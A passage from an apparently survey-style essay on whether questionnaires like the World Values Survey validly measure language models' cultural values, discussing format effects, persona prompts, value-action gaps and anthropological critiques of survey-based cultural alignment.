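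Meyer and colleagues studied personality and attitudes to risk, so their percentages may not apply to cultural values. The percentages are also shares of the variation between models, so if fine-tuning has given all models much the same personality, even a small bias will account for most of the remaining differences. Hofstede's subtraction removes any bias that is the same for every item, but the Inglehart-Welzel map does not correct for it. A preference for high numbers would raise a model's ratings of both the importance of God and the acceptability of abortion. These shift its position on the traditional-secular axis in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

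### Questions about a life the respondent does not have

When people answer a survey question about happiness, they report on their own lives, and researchers can compare their answers with other evidence, such as what friends and relatives observe. If someone claims to trust their neighbours, willingness to leave them a key is evidence for the claim. Whether language models have any experiences is disputed, but they have no neighbours or nationality. When a model answers that it is "very proud" of its nationality, no fact about the model would make the answer true or false.

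Three of the ten items on the map, on happiness, national pride and signing petitions, call for reports of this kind. The items on abortion and homosexuality call for a judgement instead, and a researcher can at least check whether the judgement a model expresses agrees with the advice it gives. The questionnaire may therefore be more valid for some items than for others, even though the map combines all ten into two numbers.

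Researchers often deal with the problem by changing the questions. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Jindřich Libovický left out World Values Survey questions about income, health and personal experience, and replaced "your life" with "human life" in others, partly to avoid refusals. The model's judgement about human life in general is then compared with people's answers about their own lives. These can differ, since someone who puts work before family may still think that family matters most in human life. A persona prompt avoids this mismatch by giving the model an imaginary life, but the model's answers then portray the persona and reveal little about the model's own orientation.

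### Four readings of one answer

If a model answers that most people can be trusted, the answer has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. It could express a value the model holds, meaning a lasting disposition that also guides its behaviour elsewhere. It could belong to a role, such as the friendly assistant that fine-tuning produces. It could be a forecast of the words that would probably follow such a question in the training text. Or it could be a product of the format, if the model tends to pick the first option.

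| Reading | If the options change order | If the role or setting changes | In advice, writing and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value the model holds | Same answer | Mostly the same, unless the model is portraying someone else | The same leaning |
| A role it plays | Same answer | Changes with the role | The same leaning only where the task calls for the same role |
| A forecast of likely text | Little change | Changes with the language and kind of text | Resembles what people usually write in that setting |
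| A product of the format | Different answer | No consistent pattern | No relation |

These readings can all be partly true of the same answer. The role and forecast readings are especially hard to separate, because a model plays a role by writing what a speaker in that role would be likely to write. Fine-tuning complicates the forecast reading because it rewards replies that people approve of, which may not be the most likely ones.

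The training text can also include the questionnaires themselves. Didenko and colleagues cite evidence that models were trained on at least two well-known ones, one on personality and one on basic values. Such a model could recognise what an item is about and give the answer that sounds best. To avoid this, they wrote new scenarios, and they report that the distinctions between the options also appear in the models' internal activity. This is evidence that the answers don't depend only on format, but a model can represent the difference between obedience and independence without valuing either.

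Libovický compares each conversation with a model to one survey respondent, which fits the view that a model contains many perspectives. He also compares a model to a compressed library, and it makes little sense to ask which opinion a library holds.

### When the method hides or creates a resemblance

The best support for the format reading comes from experiments that keep the question the same and change how researchers obtain the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared methods of getting closed-ended answers from models simulating individual survey participants, and found significant differences between the methods.

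Libovický tested four small models with 143 questions in English, German and Czech. The models either gave only a number or explained their reasons first. He also compared greedy decoding, which chooses words without randomness, with sampling. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B in English, as the average squared difference from Americans' mean answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model wrote | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
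|---|---|---|
| Only a number | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasons, then a number | 0.188 | 0.022 |

Between countries, the same measure ranges from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. So with one setting Mistral is much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians, and with another it is about as close to them as some Western countries are to each other. All four models looked less like people with greedy decoding than with sampling. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since a single answer can rarely equal a national average.

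Other choices, such as comparing only average answers, make models look too similar to people. Libovický calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, across respondents for people and across conversations for models, and then measured the distance between these patterns. The distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations, and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. For Mistral it was 1.62 in the setting where the model's average answers were closest to Americans'. Mistral had matched the averages by linking opinions far more strongly than people do. However, the models answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and seeing their earlier answers may have made them more consistent.

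Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested whether models resemble populations more closely when they don't have to pick an option. Five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered as a married, well-educated 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. In the two open formats, the models gave an opinion on a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable", and GPT-4o converted their replies into points on the survey's scale. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these conversions and found 95.7% correct.

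Kabir and colleagues conclude that alignment is stronger in the less constrained formats. With prompts in the local language, the ordinary multiple-choice format gave the best match in only 13.3% of cases. But the published figures for Bengali appear to contain a copying error, because for all five models, three of the four formats repeat the English figures of a neighbouring format. The results from English prompts are therefore more reliable. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match and near misses get partial credit, the English scores averaged over the five models are more mixed.

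| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 69 | 73 | 59 |
| Multiple choice, order reversed | 71 | 73 | 55 |
| Open, "take a clear stance" | 60 | 78 | 69 |
| Open, "feel free to express yourself" | 72 | 72 | 67 |

Open formats clearly did better only for the United States. For Germany, telling the model to take a clear stance gave the worst match. The study used only ten World Values Survey questions, so a single answer at the wrong end of its scale lowers the score by 10 points.

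Kabir and colleagues also used Hofstede's questionnaire, and every statistically significant match with a country's profile came from an open format. But the open format also changed the task. The model answered as a German in multiple choice, whereas in the open versions it gave an opinion on a statement about "the Germans", which is closer to predicting a population's answers than to portraying one of its members. Wedgwood and colleagues found that prediction usually gives better results, so the freedom to answer in its own words may explain little of the improvement.

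Five percent of free replies for Germany and 7% for the United States took no position, mostly on God and abortion, but none did for Bangladesh or the Philippines. Kabir and colleagues regard calling faith "a private matter" as typical of secular societies that value self-expression, so refusing to rate God's importance would itself be a culturally fitting answer. That is plausible for a German persona, but a cautious assistant also replies this way, and four countries are too few to determine which explanation is right.

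### Generating a culture and recognising one

A model can also portray people poorly despite having knowledge of their culture. *To Generate or Discriminate?* (Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) used data from 50 readers in India, Mexico and the United States, who had marked passages they did not understand in 57 English book reviews. Four models first simulated such readers. In the reverse task, they received marked passages and ranked the three countries by how likely the reader was to come from each.

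The score for a ranking is 1 if the right country comes first, ½ if it comes second and ⅓ if it comes third, so random rankings average 0.61. If models had learned only stereotypes, they should recognise simulated readers more easily than real ones, because the simulated readers would share those stereotypes. The three smaller models mostly fit this prediction. But when GPT-4o judged passages from a single review, it recognised real readers better than simulated ones, including those it had simulated itself. It had apparently learned more about real readers than it used when simulating them.

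When the models saw all the passages that one reader had marked across reviews, their scores fell to nearly chance, so knowledge of a country's readers helped little with an individual. When simulating readers, models marked "FDA", the American drug regulator, as unfamiliar even to those whose history suggested that they knew American culture well. The study gives a reason to distrust simulated answers in general, but it does not directly measure anyone's culture, because understanding a review is different from holding a value.

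### Do survey answers predict conduct?

If a questionnaire measures a disposition, its results should agree with what a model does elsewhere. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, ran one of the largest tests of this agreement. They presented 5,144 situations, from everyday dilemmas to conflicts about using AI, to 35 versions of models whose parameters anyone can download. For each situation, a model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and wrote a response of its own.

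In one situation, GLM-4.7 rated a response about support and financial advice highest. When it compared responses in pairs, a different one won all eight comparisons. Its own reply focused on legal options, safety and regaining control, so an average of the three results would not describe any of them.

Only 17 of the 35 versions produced complete data. The researchers converted the results into rankings of ten basic values, such as security and tradition. The models also answered a separate 40-item questionnaire about basic values. Didenko and colleagues report how well those answers agreed with the free replies of 14 models.

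| Rankings of values inferred from | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free replies | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free replies | 0.43 |
| Separate questionnaire and free replies | 0.04 |

Ratings of a particular response predicted later choices about the same situation fairly well, but answers to the general questionnaire predicted almost nothing about what the models wrote. This is a problem for studies of cultural alignment, which mostly rely on general questions.

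Free text is hard to score, so some of the disagreement is measurement error. One of the five scoring methods found values in only 53% of the replies, while the others found them in at least 96%. Error lowers a correlation roughly as follows:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the ratings had a reliability of 0.9 and the scoring of the text only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.64 would be measured as 0.43. Correcting the questionnaire's correlation for the same unreliability would still leave it below 0.1, so scoring errors of this size cannot explain the questionnaire's failure.

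When Chetvergov and colleagues later offered the models a choice between their own earlier reply and responses written by others, all 17 versions that met the study's reporting criteria preferred their own, even when the values in that reply differed from those in their ratings. The median score was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the other response) to 1 (always choosing their own). A model can therefore recognise or favour its own way of writing without having a single set of values.

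Smaller comparisons also found weak links between models' stated values and their behaviour. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six models to state values in various cultural settings and then to choose actions based on those values. The gaps between stated values and chosen actions were substantial and varied with the value, the culture and the topic. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Kovač and colleagues in which models' stated values had a correlation of less than 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task.

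Social psychologists have long known that people also fail to live up to their stated values, so a gap between a model's answers and its behaviour does not by itself make a questionnaire invalid. A fair test would compare the size of this gap in models and in people on the same tasks. Some evidence also supports questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues at Meta found that the lean towards secular and self-expression values appears in chatbots' ordinary replies as well as in questionnaires. Models' behaviour is therefore much better evidence for a broad lean than for a detailed cultural profile.

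One response is to stop relying on questionnaires. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* proposes inferring cultural values from open-ended writing, where they appear indirectly. Even a writing task may be too easy a test. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, cites a study in which AI agents showed markedly weaker cultural awareness when browsing live websites than in simpler tests.

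### Culture as something people do

Some anthropologists and sociolinguists think that moving from questionnaires to behaviour would not be enough. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) rejects the assumption that values are pre-existing quantities that researchers can extract from answers or choices. She uses the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where men bet a large part of their annual income at even odds on the clearly weaker bird. The bets expressed loyalty and protected people's standing, but only someone who knew the relationships around the ring could see that. An observer who inferred the men's preferences from the bets alone would conclude that they were bad at gambling.

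*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) uses another of Geertz's examples, in which a wink and a twitch are the same eyelid movement but only the wink communicates something. Survey answers can hide a similar difference. Two people may both say that family is "very important" when one means sending money home every month and the other means phoning on Sundays. A model that gives the same answer has matched their words but hasn't shown that it could advise either of them well.

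They conclude that cultural alignment exists only in particular interactions, not in the model itself, because it is users who find cultural meaning in a reply. For a reply to succeed, the model must represent a limited cultural context, be able to express more than surface facts, and attend to the cues in the user's request. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask whether GPT-4o itself is closer to Finland or to Jordan.

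In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) explain why more data about nations would not solve the problem. In the sociolinguistic theory they adopt, people create culture through interaction, one person can take on several cultural roles in a day, and the nation is only one of the levels at which identity exists. Yet of 57 papers on culture in language technology from 2022 to 2024, 36% used nationality to mark the boundaries of cultures. In 37% of the papers, researchers acknowledged that their stand-in for culture was limited or too coarse.

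Zhou and colleagues use the word "pop" to show how a fact becomes a stereotype. Many people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", so the word is evidence of where a speaker comes from. But the idea that Midwesterners say "pop" is also part of shared culture, and people repeat it whether or not a given Midwesterner talks that way. Zhou and colleagues argue that programs which mine online discussions for cultural facts mainly collect stereotypes like this one. The argument also applies to a model's answers, because the model learned from such discussions. It applies less to the human answers they are compared with, because survey respondents answer for themselves.

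Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to the content of surveys. They define a group's culture as whatever the group regards as its own and as binding its members together, and argue that surveys organised by class, education or Hofstede's dimensions miss most of this. They also think a test should not name the country. For example, if someone asks in Chinese what a nuclear family is, and a model describes two parents living alone with their children, the answer suggests a poor fit with Chinese culture. They wrote tests for one culture under new guidelines, and these distinguished models specialised for that culture from other models. But the tests mainly measure what a model knows and can handle, and a model could understand every local reference and still give advice that most local people would consider improper.

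### What a partial measure is good for

Defenders of surveys can accept much of this. Bagheri Nezhad, who reviewed more than 50 papers, treats surveys and other stand-ins for culture as "partial windows" that are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for the whole. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, a person's country predicted how well a model matched them, though only weakly. And although people create culture in interaction, their interactions still form patterns, some of which differ between countries.

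The main advantage of surveys is that they allow comparison. Researchers can put the same question to people in dozens of countries, and to last year's model and this year's, and see whether the new version has moved away from a population's answers. Close study of a single community cannot show this. Anthropologists have also been wrong about the people they studied. Schmer-Galunder admits that her discipline developed many of its concepts in the service of colonial administrations and imposed its own categories on communities that had no part in defining them.

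This defence works only if the comparison is about something that matters to the people involved. A thermometer makes it easy to compare patients, but it is a bad way to find out who is in pain. Relying on comparable figures can also lead researchers to focus on whatever is already easy to count. Bagheri Nezhad cites a review of 105 cultural alignment tests, which found that the tests concentrated on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories.

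The critics propose evaluating models with particular communities instead. Orlowski and colleagues suggest collecting feedback from users of different backgrounds, observing how they use a model in daily life, and repeatedly testing its replies with them. Bagheri Nezhad gives the example of Denmark, where questions written by native speakers tested a model's cultural awareness better than automatic translations did. In other examples, working with communities changed which stereotypes and harms the tests covered. Zhou and colleagues also recommend replacing the goal of general cultural competence with the more modest one of localisation, which means making a system work for specific users in a specific setting.

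Such evaluations are slow and hard to generalise. Anthropological fieldwork takes one to three years, which Schmer-Galunder herself calls impractical here, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Evaluators also have to decide who speaks for the community, so they still face the problem of choosing a population, on a smaller scale. Jordanian students in Amman may want different things from an assistant than their grandparents do.

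The two approaches could be used to test each other. A researcher could use survey questions to find the subjects on which models differ most in how closely their answers match Jordanians' answers, then have Jordanians ask each model their own questions on those subjects and judge the replies. If the models with the closest survey answers also gave the replies that Jordanians found most fitting, the questionnaire would be valid at least for predicting which models give fitting replies. None of these studies made that comparison.
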